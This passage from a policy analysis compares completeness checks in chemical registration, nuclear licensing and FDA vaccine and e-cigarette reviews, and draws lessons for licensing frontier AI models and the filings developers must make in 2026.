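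Suppose an office receives 15 applications a month and has the staff to check 10. If applications count as complete when the office misses its deadline, five unchecked applications go into full review every month, and reviewers find the gaps there. If applications instead wait until the office responds, 60 applicants are waiting after a year. The backlog creates extra work for the office only under the first default, so that default gives it a reason to hire more staff or shorten its checklist.

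But deeming an application complete by default also tempts officials to protect themselves by objecting to something before the deadline. The federal air rules make this easy because almost any question is enough. California makes it harder by limiting objections to a published list and to the items in the agency's first letter. Deemed completeness therefore protects applicants much better when officials can't add to the list.

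The effect of delay also depends on whether the applicant is already operating. A company that wants to build a new plant earns nothing from it until the permit arrives. The owner of an old dam or refinery keeps earning money under the old terms, and the delay harms people downstream or downwind who might have benefited from stricter ones. For an existing plant, a default meant to punish the applicant for an incomplete file may therefore reward it. The choice of default for AI would also depend on whether the model is already on the market, since a developer whose model is on sale can wait more easily than one whose model is not.

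Referral to a higher authority avoids treating an unread application as complete, but it works only if that authority acts. When a state stalls on renewing an air permit, the eCFR allows but does not require the EPA to terminate the permit or to revoke and reissue it, and EPA staff may have their own backlog. California avoids this problem by setting a deadline for the body that hears an appeal.

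## What passing the check does not show: chemical registration and nuclear licensing

A refinery or a builder whose application counts as complete still has to pass a full review. But under the European Union's chemicals law, a company can generally start selling a substance once its file passes the completeness review, and most files have never had a full review. Later studies of these files show how much a completeness review can miss.

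Under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by submitting a dossier on the substance's properties and hazards. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR (2018), describes the principle as "no data, no market." For large volumes, the dossier must cover long-term effects on people and the environment, which can take extensive and costly studies.

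Under Article 20 of REACH, ECHA must confirm that the company has provided every required element, but this check must not include "an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. ECHA judges quality in a substantive review called a "compliance check," which it does after registration and only for some dossiers. The FDA draws much the same distinction between filing issues and review issues.

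### Dossiers with nothing in them

At first ECHA left the completeness check entirely to software. Fasey, who sat on ECHA's appeal board, and Bolzonello, who advised it, explain in *Administrative Precedent and the Application of the REACH Regulation* (2019) that the software checked whether the relevant fields contained text, but not whether the text meant anything. ECHA also gave companies the software, so they could check before filing whether their entries would pass. In early 2011, after the first registration deadline, ECHA reported 20,175 positive decisions and 26 rejections, with other dossiers still waiting for information or payment.

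A dispute over charcoal showed how little the software required. In March 2013 REACheck Solutions, a German company leading a group that had registered charcoal jointly, complained to ECHA that other companies were registering it on their own, some with dossiers that had no real content. That July a Bulgarian company, Nikimol, filed a separate dossier, and ECHA declared it complete three days later.

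REACheck appealed. ECHA argued that Nikimol had put text into all the necessary fields, but conceded that the text "clearly does not satisfy the information requirements," according to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016). During the dispute, the number of separate charcoal registrations rose from 9 to 111, though some may not have been empty.

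A check for presence rewards companies for filling in fields. A token entry, supplied only so that a field isn't blank, costs almost nothing, while a real study can be expensive. Companies that paid for studies were competing with companies that hadn't. Sharing the software also helped honest companies find gaps, as the FDA's electronic device form does. The problem was that no person read the dossier afterwards.

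The board ruled in March 2016 that ECHA had failed to check Nikimol's dossier properly. ECHA had called automation a "practical necessity," but the board held that neither the limits of the software nor the short deadlines excused the agency from its duty. It also held that confirming the required elements are present is not the same as assessing their quality. An official can check whether an entry summarizes a study without judging the study's quality.

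### What staff now check by hand

In June 2016, ECHA added a manual check in which staff read specific parts of a dossier if certain features trigger a review. By February 2017 they had checked 1,653 dossiers, a third of those submitted, and had sent back 329 (20 percent), according to Teknoscienze's *REACH NEWS*. The most common problems were in how the company identified its substance (180 dossiers) and how it justified leaving out data (136). Companies fixed 95 percent of the returned dossiers on the second attempt.

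ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) sets out the current rules. The words "not available" don't count as a chemical name, and an unfilled template doesn't count as a description of how the company makes the substance. ECHA still offers companies software to test their dossiers, but warns that a clean result does not guarantee a complete dossier, because the software does not cover the manual checks.

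When a company explains an omission, ECHA examines the reason more closely than the FDA's device reviewers, who accept any reason, but less closely than the FDA's drug reviewers, who weigh the merits. ECHA staff check whether REACH allows that kind of reason and whether the company has given the required details. For example, a company that says a test is technically impossible must name the method it tried and the property of the substance that prevented the test from working.

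An AI regulator could use the same approach when developers leave out a test. It would stop one-sentence excuses without requiring officials to decide whether a developer's explanation is right. ECHA departs from this approach for a few rare omissions, where it requires a justification that is "scientifically fully substantiated." Staff can hardly confirm that without judging the science.

Since April 2020, staff have also checked parts of the chemical safety report, in which a company assesses the risks from its substance. According to ECHA's *Revised completeness check to be launched in April 2020* (2019), every use the company lists must have a matching exposure scenario, which sets out the conditions for using the substance safely. Token entries are less likely to pass a check like this because two parts of the file have to agree. Officials could similarly check that every use in a safety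 case's scope has matching evidence.

ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025 and checked 31 percent of them by hand, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It asked companies for updates 639 times and issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones. Even if every update request followed a manual check, staff found problems in only about 15 percent of the dossiers they read, compared with 20 percent in the first months. Companies have probably learned what staff look for, although the dossiers that trigger a manual check may also have changed.

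### What closer reviews found

Closer reviews have found serious gaps in many registered dossiers. ECHA did 184 compliance checks in 2016 and found important information missing in 168 of them (91 percent), according to Food Packaging Forum's *Toxicological data missing in REACH registration dossiers* (2017). In 2018 it checked 286 registrations and asked for more information on 211 (74 percent; Food Packaging Forum, 2019). ECHA concentrates on substances that may be dangerous and dossiers that may have gaps, so gaps are probably less common among all dossiers than these rates suggest. ECHA reports that it concluded 190 checks in 2025 but does not separate those that found gaps from those that needed no action.

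In a more representative study, BfR and the German Environment Agency examined more than 3,800 dossiers for substances registered at 100 tonnes a year or more, and judged the data on subjects such as genetic damage and harm to reproduction. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, for which the researchers screened 2,053 dossiers and fully checked 500. On average, 45 percent of the entries on a subject met the requirements, 24 percent did not, and the researchers could not settle the other 31 percent. Failure rates ranged from 9 to 46 percent, depending on the subject.

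Compliance was worse for larger-volume substances, although the law requires more data for them. For substances at 1,000 tonnes or more, BfR reported averages of 31 percent compliant and 32 percent non-compliant.

*REACH Compliance*, from the German environment ministry (BMUV), reports that an earlier part of the project counted whole dossiers and found deficiencies in 58 percent of the 1,814 it could evaluate. This figure is higher partly because failing on a single subject made the whole dossier non-compliant. ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) dates these dossiers to 2010, so the figure does not show how well the manual check works.

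The manual check would probably miss many of the same faults. Often the company had tested something other than the substance it registered, or had not followed the right test guidelines. In both cases the study exists, and someone has to read it closely to find the problem. Companies also departed from the standard tests for about 70 percent of the subjects, according to BfR, and the alternative data or justifications they offered were often inadequate. A completeness review would presumably miss many weaknesses in safety cases for the same reason.

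The EU responded in 2019 by raising the legal target for ECHA's compliance checks from 5 percent of dossiers to 20 percent. ECHA had checked 21 percent by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra (2024). By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5 percent, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

In a 2016 campaign, ECHA also went back to 39 old registrations that lacked data because a study had not been ready when the company filed. Companies adequately updated 35 of them, and ECHA revoked two, according to EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* (2017). In a 2026 report on how the law is working, ECHA still listed poor data and late updates among the main challenges, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

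Article 20 forbids ECHA to use the completeness check to measure quality, so the German findings don't show that the check failed. This limit does not excuse the charcoal case, where required elements were absent. Because the check can't assess quality, the later review is essential, but ECHA has not done one for more than three-quarters of dossiers.

An AI licensing law would avoid this weakness if it required every safety case to pass substantive review before the developer released the model. It would have the same weakness if developers could release a model as soon as officials accepted the file and only a sample of files received full review.

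### A reactor application accepted with known gaps

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does a full review before it licenses a reactor, but it first decides whether the application is complete enough for "docketing," or formal acceptance for review. *Oklo Inc* (2022), an NRC letter denying an application from the reactor company Oklo, describes the test. Staff must find enough information, in both scope and depth, to finish the technical review within a predictable time. This test is more demanding than ECHA's, because an application can fail if a section is present but too thin for staff to plan their work.

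When staff find significant gaps, they normally list them all in a letter and do not docket the application. The company generally has up to six months to fill the gaps and may withdraw if it can't.

The NRC made an exception for Oklo. In March 2020 the company applied to build and operate Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt reactor, at Idaho National Laboratory. Staff found so many gaps that they couldn't set a schedule, but in June they docketed the application under what the NRC calls a "novel, two-step process." Oklo would first spend about five months supplying information on four basic topics. Staff would then set a schedule and begin the full review.

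Oklo and the NRC never settled two of the topics: the "maximum credible accident," which is the worst accident the company considers believable for its design, and which equipment has to count as safety-related. Oklo had developed its own methods for both and asserted that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. If that was right, Oklo had much less equipment to document. The NRC complained that Oklo had not explained in enough detail how it reached these conclusions.

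Staff held public meetings with Oklo in August 2020, sent written questions in September and began auditing its analysis in October. In November they told the company its answers were still insufficient. Oklo asked for a pause in December, and in July 2021 it submitted two general reports on its methods. Staff reviewed each report for completeness and found that both contained concepts instead of methods another engineer could repeat. Oklo revised both reports, but staff found nothing substantively new in the revisions. On January 6, 2022, the NRC denied the application for failure to supply information.

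This chronology comes from the NRC, which was defending its decision, but it shows that Oklo answered questions, let staff examine internal documents and revised its reports. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about how much explanation a new method needs. After the denial, Oklo said it was "eager to continue moving forward" on the project with the NRC, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022). The NRC had allowed Oklo to demand a hearing or apply again.

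ECHA's software missed the gaps in Nikimol's dossier, but NRC staff accepted Oklo's application knowing it had gaps. Under the usual procedure, Oklo would probably have run out of time to fill them around December 2020, thirteen months before the denial. The exception can't explain all of the delay, because Oklo asked for the pause. Oklo also got detailed feedback during that time. The NRC later told Oklo that it would not docket another incomplete application.

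Oklo's early meetings with the NRC had not prevented the problem. They covered many subjects before it applied, but Oklo then changed its design and did not incorporate the staff's feedback. It had also tried out an industry method, later endorsed by the NRC, for choosing which accidents to analyze, but then based its application on a different method. AI developers could have the same problem if officials advise them on one version of a model and they submit another.

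### Acceptance mistaken for approval

World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* correctly noted that the NRC had "accepted" the application in 2020. But a reader could easily take the word to mean that the NRC had been satisfied with the application, when staff had already found it inadequate. A REACH registration number is similarly ambiguous, because a customer cannot tell from it whether anyone at ECHA has assessed the studies.

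Neither case shows how many customers or investors were misled. But a company has an interest in presenting acceptance as an endorsement, and the risk of misleading people would be greater for AI, because "the regulator accepted our safety case" sounds like a finding that the model is safe. The safety case could also become a paper exercise if the developer's own managers draw the same conclusion and stop looking for problems.

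A refusal can be mistaken for a judgment that the application is unsafe or lacks merit. The NRC told Oklo that its denial was "not a determination on the safety, security, or merits of the application." An AI regulator could put a similar sentence in its acceptance letters, list what staff had and had not examined, and require developers to repeat that sentence whenever they advertise that their file was accepted.

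## When a threshold refusal decides the merits: Moderna's flu vaccine and flavored e-cigarettes

Oklo's application had gaps that NRC staff had asked the company to fill, so the agency could plausibly say that its denial was not a judgment on the merits. That was harder for the FDA to say when it refused to file Moderna's flu vaccine application in February 2026, because it objected to the design of the main trial, which Moderna had finished and included in the application. The agency reversed the refusal two weeks later and approved the vaccine in August. The FDA's 2021 denials of flavored e-cigarette applications were decisions on the merits, but the review behind them came close to checking only whether certain kinds of study were present.

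### The advice, the refusal and the reversal

Moderna's flu vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind the company's COVID-19 shot. In the main trial, Moderna compared the flu vaccine with a standard-dose one. For people aged 65 and older, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prefers three stronger types, including a high-dose shot. The dispute was over whether Moderna should have given one of these stronger vaccines to older people in the comparison group.

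Most of the dates in the table come from a statement by Moderna (2026) and a briefing paper by FDA (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Moderna sends the FDA its trial plan, and staff comment in writing |
| September 2024 | The trial begins |
| August 2025 | Moderna and the FDA meet before filing, and staff raise the comparison vaccine as an issue |
| December 5, 2025 | The FDA receives the application |
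| February 3, 2026 | On day 60, the last day allowed, the FDA refuses to file it |
| February 10 | Moderna announces the refusal and publishes the letter |
| February 17 | The FDA files the application, and Moderna announces this the next day |
| June 18 | The FDA's outside advisers meet and unanimously back the vaccine |
| August 5 | The FDA approves it |

Both sides rely on the 2024 advice, which Moderna quotes. FDA staff wrote that "it would be acceptable to use a licensed standard dose influenza vaccine," but they recommended one of the preferred vaccines for participants over 65. They said the results might help the CDC's advisers decide whom to recommend the new vaccine for. In the quoted passage, they did not say that the FDA would need the stronger comparison to license it. They also agreed to Moderna's plan for what to tell older participants on the consent form if the company kept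 the standard dose.

Moderna kept the standard vaccine as the comparator in its trial, which enrolled 40,805 people aged 50 and older in 11 countries. Moderna's *Sponsor Briefing Document* (2026) explains the choice partly by the countries' differing standards of care. About 2.0 percent of the people who received the new vaccine had confirmed flu, compared with 2.8 percent of those who received the standard one.

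At the meeting in August 2025, staff warned that the comparison would be a "significant issue during review" and asked for more analysis of it. Moderna added results from a separate trial of about 3,000 people aged 65 and older, in which its vaccine produced a stronger antibody response than a high-dose shot did. That trial did not measure how many people caught the flu.

Vinay Prasad, then the head of the FDA's vaccine center, signed the refusal letter himself. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026), a law firm's alert, quotes the letter's only reason for refusing. Prasad wrote that the vaccine given to the comparison group did not reflect "the best-available standard of care" in the United States. The center therefore did not consider the trial "adequate and well-controlled," which made the application "on its face, inadequate for review."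 He added that this was consistent with the advice Moderna had received before the study.

This reasoning treats a criticized trial as if it were missing from the application. An official could use the same reasoning to refuse almost any application by calling its main study inadequate.

Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Prasad overruled career staff who objected to the refusal and warned of a lawsuit. Prasad also reportedly told staff that he wanted to issue more refusals so that he could reject applications before the agency had to evaluate them. BioSpace's *All the Ways Moderna’s Flu Vaccine Rejection Letter Shocked Us* cites a STAT News report, based on three agency officials, that the overruled staff included David Kaslow, the head of the vaccines office. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. If the remark about issuing more refusals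 is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that Prasad saw the filing stage as a way to reject products.

Moderna met with the FDA, and the two sides reached a compromise. As Neergaard (2026), in *Moderna says FDA will now consider its new mRNA flu shot*, reported, the company would seek full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and older, with another study once the vaccine was on sale. (Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on an early indicator, here the antibody response, while the company gathers proof of the benefit.)

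The FDA reversed its refusal within two weeks, too soon for Moderna to have run a new trial. Moderna instead changed what it was asking for and committed to a later study, which suggests that a discussion during the review could have settled the matter. The refusal did not delay the decision, because August 5 was eight months after the FDA received the application, the usual time for a priority review of a new product. BioPharm International (2026) attributes the reversal to public backlash as well as the meeting, and the public record does not show which mattered more. Few companies could have created the same pressure. Moderna published its refusal letter, while most drug companies never disclose a refusal.

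### Whether the comparison was a reason to refuse

Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the health department, said Moderna "refused to follow very clear FDA guidance from 2024" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *FDA refuses to review Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine application*). He also made the ethical argument that Moderna had exposed older participants to a greater risk of severe illness by giving them a weaker vaccine than the one recommended for them.

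There is also a scientific argument for testing new vaccines against the preferred ones. Doctors choosing a vaccine for a 75-year-old want to know whether the new one works better than what that patient would otherwise get, and beating a standard dose does not show that. The FDA's June briefing paper cited international guidance from 2000 on choosing control groups and concluded that trials in this age group should use the preferred vaccines as the comparator.

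Critics replied that the FDA had accepted the design. CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion article by a Stanford infectious disease physician, notes that the FDA licensed the leading high-dose vaccine, Fluzone High-Dose, after a trial against a standard-dose shot. It reduced flu cases by 24.2 percent, close to the 26.6 percent in Moderna's trial. Moderna added that neither the rule on well-controlled studies nor the FDA's flu vaccine guidance mentions a "best-available standard of care."

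The comparison with Fluzone High-Dose is weaker than it looks, because the preferred vaccines were not yet the standard of care when its maker ran the trial. A regulator can reasonably expect more of a newcomer once better products exist. But the physician also questioned how much better the high-dose shots are. In a Danish trial of 332,438 older people, they did not significantly reduce hospital stays for flu or pneumonia, the trial's main measure, though they did reduce stays for flu alone. Deciding how much the choice of comparison vaccine matters requires weighing such evidence during substantive review.

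The FDA eventually reviewed the application. According to its *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (2026), the main trial's results in people 65 and older were "insufficient to serve as the primary basis for approval" because the trial compared Moderna's vaccine with a standard-dose flu vaccine. The reviewers treated those results as supporting evidence and relied mainly on the antibody trial for that age group. The objection to the comparison was therefore sound, but it justified limiting the approval rather than refusing to review the application.

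It also applied to only part of the application. The CDC does not prefer the stronger vaccines for people aged 50 to 64, and the FDA based its full approval for that group on the main trial. Even if the FDA was right about older people, its letter did not explain why it could not review the rest.

Staff completed the review on the usual schedule without a new trial, so it is hard to describe the application as unreviewable. This is stronger evidence that the refusal was wrong than the approval, which does not by itself prove it because the application had changed and the two decisions were about different questions.

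### The vaccine center's own rules

The refusal does not meet the prior-communication rule in the drug center's manual, because staff had called the standard dose acceptable in writing and only recommended something better. In 2025 they described the comparison as an issue for the "review," which implied that a review would take place. Moderna ignored a recommendation, which is different from proceeding after a warning that the design is unacceptable. That difference answers the government's best argument, that a sensible company follows a recommendation.

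However, that manual does not bind the vaccine center, which has its own procedure, FDA's *SOPP 8404* (2025). The center issued the current version on December 15, 2025, ten days after Moderna applied. *SOPP 8404* has no equivalent rule about earlier advice, but like the manual, it separates grounds for refusal from problems for the full review, such as "nuances of study design."

Prasad could point to other parts of the procedure. It lists "scientific incompleteness," such as missing critical data, as a ground for refusal. Reviewers using its clinical checklist, like those using the drug center's, must also check whether all the main studies "appear to be adequate and well-controlled," nearly the same words he used in his letter. But under the procedure's checklist, reviewers judge this by the division's current policies or by what the division had previously agreed with the applicant. Moderna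 could argue that the 2024 letter was such an agreement.

On balance, the refusal fits the center's procedure poorly, but the procedure was loose enough that Prasad could argue for the refusal, because one checklist item involves a judgment about quality. If the item had required only a controlled trial and an explanation of the choice of control, the file would have met it.

Prasad's signature on the letter was also unusual. Under the procedure, the director of the relevant review office signs refusal letters or names someone to do so. The center's director is supposed to attend a briefing before the decision is final, so Prasad's involvement was normal, but by signing the letter he made the refusal harder to appeal. The center's director is the most senior deciding official listed for internal disputes in FDA's *SOPP 8005*, so a company whose refusal comes from the director has nobody higher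 to appeal to within the center.

Moderna could still have filed over protest, but the review would have taken much longer. It had used a priority review voucher, which entitles the holder to a faster review. Under FDA's *SOPP 8404.1* (2023, reissued April 2026), however, protested applications get a standard review, timed from the date of the protest. The compromise kept the August date, whereas a ten-month review from a February 18 protest would have ended in mid-December at the earliest, too late for the start of the flu season.

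### Millions of e-cigarettes

The FDA's tobacco center, by contrast, had far more applications than it could read. Under a 2009 law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must first get the FDA's authorization by showing that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health." The FDA weighs the chance that smokers will switch to the product against the chance that people who don't use tobacco, especially teenagers, will start.

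The FDA extended these requirements to e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands of products were already on sale. After a lawsuit by health groups, a federal court set a deadline for applications, which eventually fell on September 9, 2020. Companies that applied on time could generally keep selling for up to a year while the FDA reviewed their products. Like the application shield for air permits, this gave them a reason to file even a weak application.

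By the deadline, more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products. The number is high because each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size can count as a separate product. In August 2021 the FDA refused to file applications from one company, JD Nova Group, for about 4.5 million products, roughly two-thirds of the total. The agency said the applications lacked required content.

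A second wave of applications came in 2022, after Congress gave the FDA authority over products made with synthetic nicotine. Companies applied for about one million products, and the FDA refused to accept applications for more than 800,000. The tobacco center's acceptance rule covers simple matters, such as whether the application is in English, identifies the product and includes an environmental assessment.

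These numbers far exceed the refusals of drug applications, but they are not evidence that officials were using the screen to judge the e-cigarettes themselves. One company accounted for most of the first wave, and any official can confirm that an environmental assessment is missing. If the FDA applied its list evenly, a screen should produce mass refusals when a deadline rewards companies for filing unfinished applications.

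### The "fatal flaw" review

The FDA had a very large number of applications for flavored products to decide before the one-year period ended in September 2021. In an internal memo dated July 9, 2021, its Office of Science proposed a "fatal flaw" review. In this "simple review," staff would look for the "necessary type of studies," either a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to different products by chance, or a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same users over time. The FDA would probably deny an application that had neither.

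The studies were meant to show that a flavor such as mango or custard helps adult smokers switch or cut down more than a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette does. The FDA reasoned that sweet flavors attract teenagers, so a company had to show an extra benefit for adults that made up for the extra risk.

The agency replaced the memo in August, then withdrew the replacement shortly before announcing its first denials. It maintained that reviewers had also looked for other reliable evidence of a benefit to adult smokers. By September 9 it had denied applications for more than 946,000 flavored products, saying they lacked sufficient evidence of that benefit.

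Checking whether an application contains certain studies can settle the merits against the applicant, but only if nothing else in the file could make up for their absence. Suppose the law required proof that a flavor helps adults quit smoking, and an application contained no evidence about that flavor and adults. A reviewer could deny it without reading the chapter on manufacturing. In the e-cigarette applications, the difficulty was the marketing plans, which described how companies would keep their products away from teenagers. A convincing plan would lower the risk and therefore the benefit needed to outweigh it. The FDA had told companies that these plans were important, but it decided not to evaluate them, to save time and effort. It argued that its experience with earlier plans gave it no reason to expect new ones to work.

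The FDA called these decisions marketing denials, not refusals to file. Unlike a refusal to file, a denial is a formal finding that the company has not met the legal standard, but it also gives the company a clear right to challenge it in court.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Many companies challenged the denials in court, and most federal appeals courts that ruled on them sided with the FDA. But in January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for two makers of flavored nicotine liquids, Triton Distribution (the trade name of Wages and White Lion Investments) and Vapetasia. The majority held that the FDA had sent companies on a "wild goose chase" by telling them they might not need long-term studies and then denying their applications for lacking them.

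The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Justice Samuel Alito's opinion applied the change-in-position doctrine, under which an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons, and takes account of people who relied on the old policy. The Court found that the FDA had not changed its position on the evidence it wanted. The agency had told companies in its guidance that they might not need long-term studies, but it had not promised that applications without them would succeed. Companies still had to supply strong scientific evidence, and the two applicants had relied largely on existing research about e-cigarettes in general.

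The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA was wrong to ignore the marketing plans, because the FDA had asked only whether the mistake mattered. Under the harmless-error rule, a court can leave an agency's decision in place if the agency's mistake did not affect it. The Court held that the Fifth Circuit had read that rule too narrowly and sent the question back.

The case concerned denials after filing, so the Court did not decide when an agency may refuse to begin a review. Under its reasoning, though, Moderna would probably have had a stronger claim than the e-cigarette companies, if a court had agreed to hear it. The e-cigarette companies lost because the FDA's guidance was general and noncommittal, whereas Moderna had a letter about its own trial in which staff called the design acceptable. The FDA also could not easily have defended its decision as a justified change of policy,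 because Prasad had written that the refusal was consistent with the earlier advice.

### Why companies seldom sue over a refusal

A court might well have declined to review the refusal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most lawsuits against federal agencies, courts generally review only "final agency action." The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences.

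A refusal to file a new drug or vaccine application may not meet the first condition, because the company can still insist on a full review. Moderna's refusal letter offered it a meeting and the option to protest. The company could have answered that the refusal completed the filing decision and immediately deprived it of part of its application fee and possibly its place in the faster review. The argument for finality is stronger when a company has no right to protest, as with generic drugs, because a refusal then ends the agency's consideration of that application.

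Tobacco law expressly allows a challenge to a denial in a federal appeals court within 30 days. In another 2025 case, *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.*, the Supreme Court held that retailers who would have sold the product can also bring such a challenge. The review provision does not mention refusals to accept or file, so a company that receives one has to challenge it under the general law and first show that the refusal is final.

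Even a company that could sue usually has little reason to. A court that finds a refusal unlawful normally sends the application back to the agency, so the company wins only a review. A drug company can get a review faster by protesting the refusal, and a company that left out a document can get one by sending the document. Moderna got its review two weeks after the refusal, before most courts would have held a hearing. A company also has to keep working with the officials who will decide whether to approve its product, and a lawsuit would reveal a refusal it might prefer to keep private.

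The prospect of a lawsuit can still restrain an agency, and staff reportedly raised that possibility with Prasad. But a screen that courts rarely examine needs other checks. A licensing law for AI could avoid the uncertainty over finality by specifying which court may review a threshold refusal and how quickly that court must rule.

### Signs that a refusal is really a merits decision

One sign that a threshold refusal decides the merits is that its stated ground is a judgment on which qualified people disagree. Officials can see whether an application includes an environmental assessment, but deciding whether a high-dose vaccine is the only acceptable comparison for older people takes scientific judgment. The FDA's own staff reportedly disagreed about whether to refuse Moderna's application. Words such as "adequate," "appropriate" and "best available" in a refusal letter deserve a close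 look, although agencies also use them in ordinary refusals.

Another is a departure from earlier advice. The most useful evidence is what officials wrote before anyone knew the results, because neither side could yet shape its account to fit the dispute. A company's complaint is not enough. BioSpace reports that ImmunityBio called a 2025 refusal of its bladder cancer drug "inconsistent" with what the FDA had told it at a meeting, but outsiders can't judge that claim without the minutes. The wording also has to be specific enough to show that the official took a position, for example by calling a design acceptable. A statement that the agency would consider any strong evidence is too vague.

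An unusual signatory is weaker evidence by itself, because a senior official may sign when a case is important or the usual person is away. It means more when the people who normally decide wanted to accept the application, since they would have had to review it. The vaccine center's procedure requires supervisors who disagree with a filing recommendation to write a memo explaining why. An inspector or a court could use those memos to tell whether the refusal came from the reviewers or from above, but outsiders rarely see them.

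The most practical test is to ask what the company would have to send to complete the application. If it is a form, dataset or report that a published rule requires, the refusal is probably really about completeness. Moderna apparently would have had to run a different trial, with tens of thousands of new participants, to replace one it had already finished. Some genuine gaps also take years to fill, such as a missing long-term cancer study in animals, but the company could have read that requirement before filing, and officials can tell that the study is missing without finding fault with an existing one.

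## What frontier AI developers must file in 2026, and with whom

A completeness review needs a document to check, an official to receive it and a consequence if part of it is missing. No American law in force in December 2026 provides all three for a safety case. Developers publish safety frameworks and reports on their models and send some information to state agencies, but no statute requires them to wait for approval before a release. A bill introduced in the Senate on December 3 would add that requirement.

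### Early access to models, without a license

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior Trump administration officials then discussed mandatory FDA-style licensing.

The president chose a voluntary arrangement instead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order he signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to design it. Developers may let the government examine their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners," who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the president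 had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier, which differed substantively only in allowing 90 days of access.

A completeness review would have little to check here, because the developer hands over a model and the order lists no documents to go with it. The benchmark that determines which models are covered is also classified, so a developer can't compare its own results with a published standard.

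Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, without asking for a filing. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime" and criticizes the lack of due process. Anthropic could not have prevented the ban by completing a filing, because no federal rule specified what to file.

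Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If officials are approving releases informally, developers lack the protections that drug companies have at the filing stage, such as a published list, a deadline and written reasons.

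### State laws that require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. By the time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions, summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

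The public receives both documents. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models the company uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law does not require anyone to confirm that a transparency report is complete, before or after the release.

A developer can satisfy the law with very little detail. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices "in cursory and general terms." The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that competitors provide. xAI's framework has more content than the European charcoal dossiers, some of which were empty, but both show the weakness of a rule that requires only that a subject be covered.

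California could still ask for more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation. If the state specified what each part of a framework must contain, it would have most of a completeness standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Bullock, its transparency provisions and Illinois's are substantially the same as California's. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write further rules. Illinois requires an outside audit, but the developer pays the auditor, and the law does not explicitly let the state write rules on what an audit must include. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by giving developers the least trouble.

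### Europe's model reports

The document closest to a safety case is the model report that developers send to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to give the AI Office this report by the time it puts a model on the European market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

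The developer must explain in the report why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification and conditions correspond to the argument and assumptions in a safety case. The report must also describe the model, document how the developer analyzed and reduced the risks, and include any reports from outside evaluators.

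A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval of the report. But Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores such a request or answers with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information." The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

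This is effectively a completeness duty. Unlike in a filing check, the Commission chooses what to ask for and when, so the developer learns what counts as a complete answer only from the request. The FDA's drug center, by comparison, has 60 days to decide whether to file an application.

### The FRONTIER Act

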